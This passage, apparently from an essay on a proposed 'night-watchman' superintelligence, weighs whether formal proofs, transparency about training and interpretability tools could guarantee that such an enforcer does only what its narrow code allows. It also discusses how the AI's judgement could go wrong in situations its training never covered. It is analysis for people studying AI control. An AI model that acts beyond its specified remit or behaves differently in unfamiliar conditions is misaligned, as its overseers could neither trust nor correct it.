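Forethought would "probably oppose" the scheme if nobody could give strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits. Engineers can already give such guarantees for some ordinary software.

Experts write a mathematical proof that a program has a specific property, and a computer checks each step. The work can be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

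Similar proofs could help secure parts of an enforcer. Engineers might prove that its software rejects any update without the right signatures, or that its weapons can't fire until a separate system approves. These are exact properties of ordinary programs, so engineers could state them mathematically and try to prove them. But a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and usually assumes that the hardware works. Cosmic rays and worn-out chips could still cause failures, and Forethought's standard allows less than one failure across all of space and time.

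The larger gap is that proofs about the software around an AI don't cover the AI's judgement. Nobody has defined "enforces only the narrow code" in exact mathematical terms, and a proof that a program handles memory correctly doesn't show whether the AI running on it will mistake a peaceful factory for a threat. The enforcer would probably also have to improve itself to stay ahead of the colonies, as *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* expects. Each improved version would need a new guarantee, perhaps from a system less capable than the one it was checking.

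Developers now shape an AI's judgement mainly through training. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would let the major powers check that nobody had tampered with the AI and that its training followed the agreed rules, though it leaves open whether they could expect so much openness. Even complete openness would show only what the AI was trained to do, and it might behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. An enforcer would spend billions of years in situations its training hadn't covered, among minds and machines nobody had imagined. Anthropic's tools for putting a model's internal workings into plain language make unsafe behaviour easier to detect, but they can't prove that it will never occur.

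Current methods may improve enormously before anyone launches an interstellar probe, and the parties could wait for those improvements. They could probably guarantee some border rules first, because engineers can state those in physical terms, such as a limit on the mass leaving a star system or on the energy of a collision. The rule on rival superintelligences would be harder to guarantee, since it depends on what another mind could do.

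Suffering has no agreed physical measure. Forethought includes a ban on suffering in the code that its nightwatchman must enforce, but this is the only rule that would protect the first party's prisoners, and it is also the rule for which Forethought's own condition is hardest to meet. The parties could come closer to meeting that condition by replacing the ban with more exact rules, such as a ban on unlicensed copies of human brains and a requirement that every complex program include a stop signal. An enforcer with those rules would miss some victims, but the parties would have a much better chance of proving that it did nothing beyond enforcing them.
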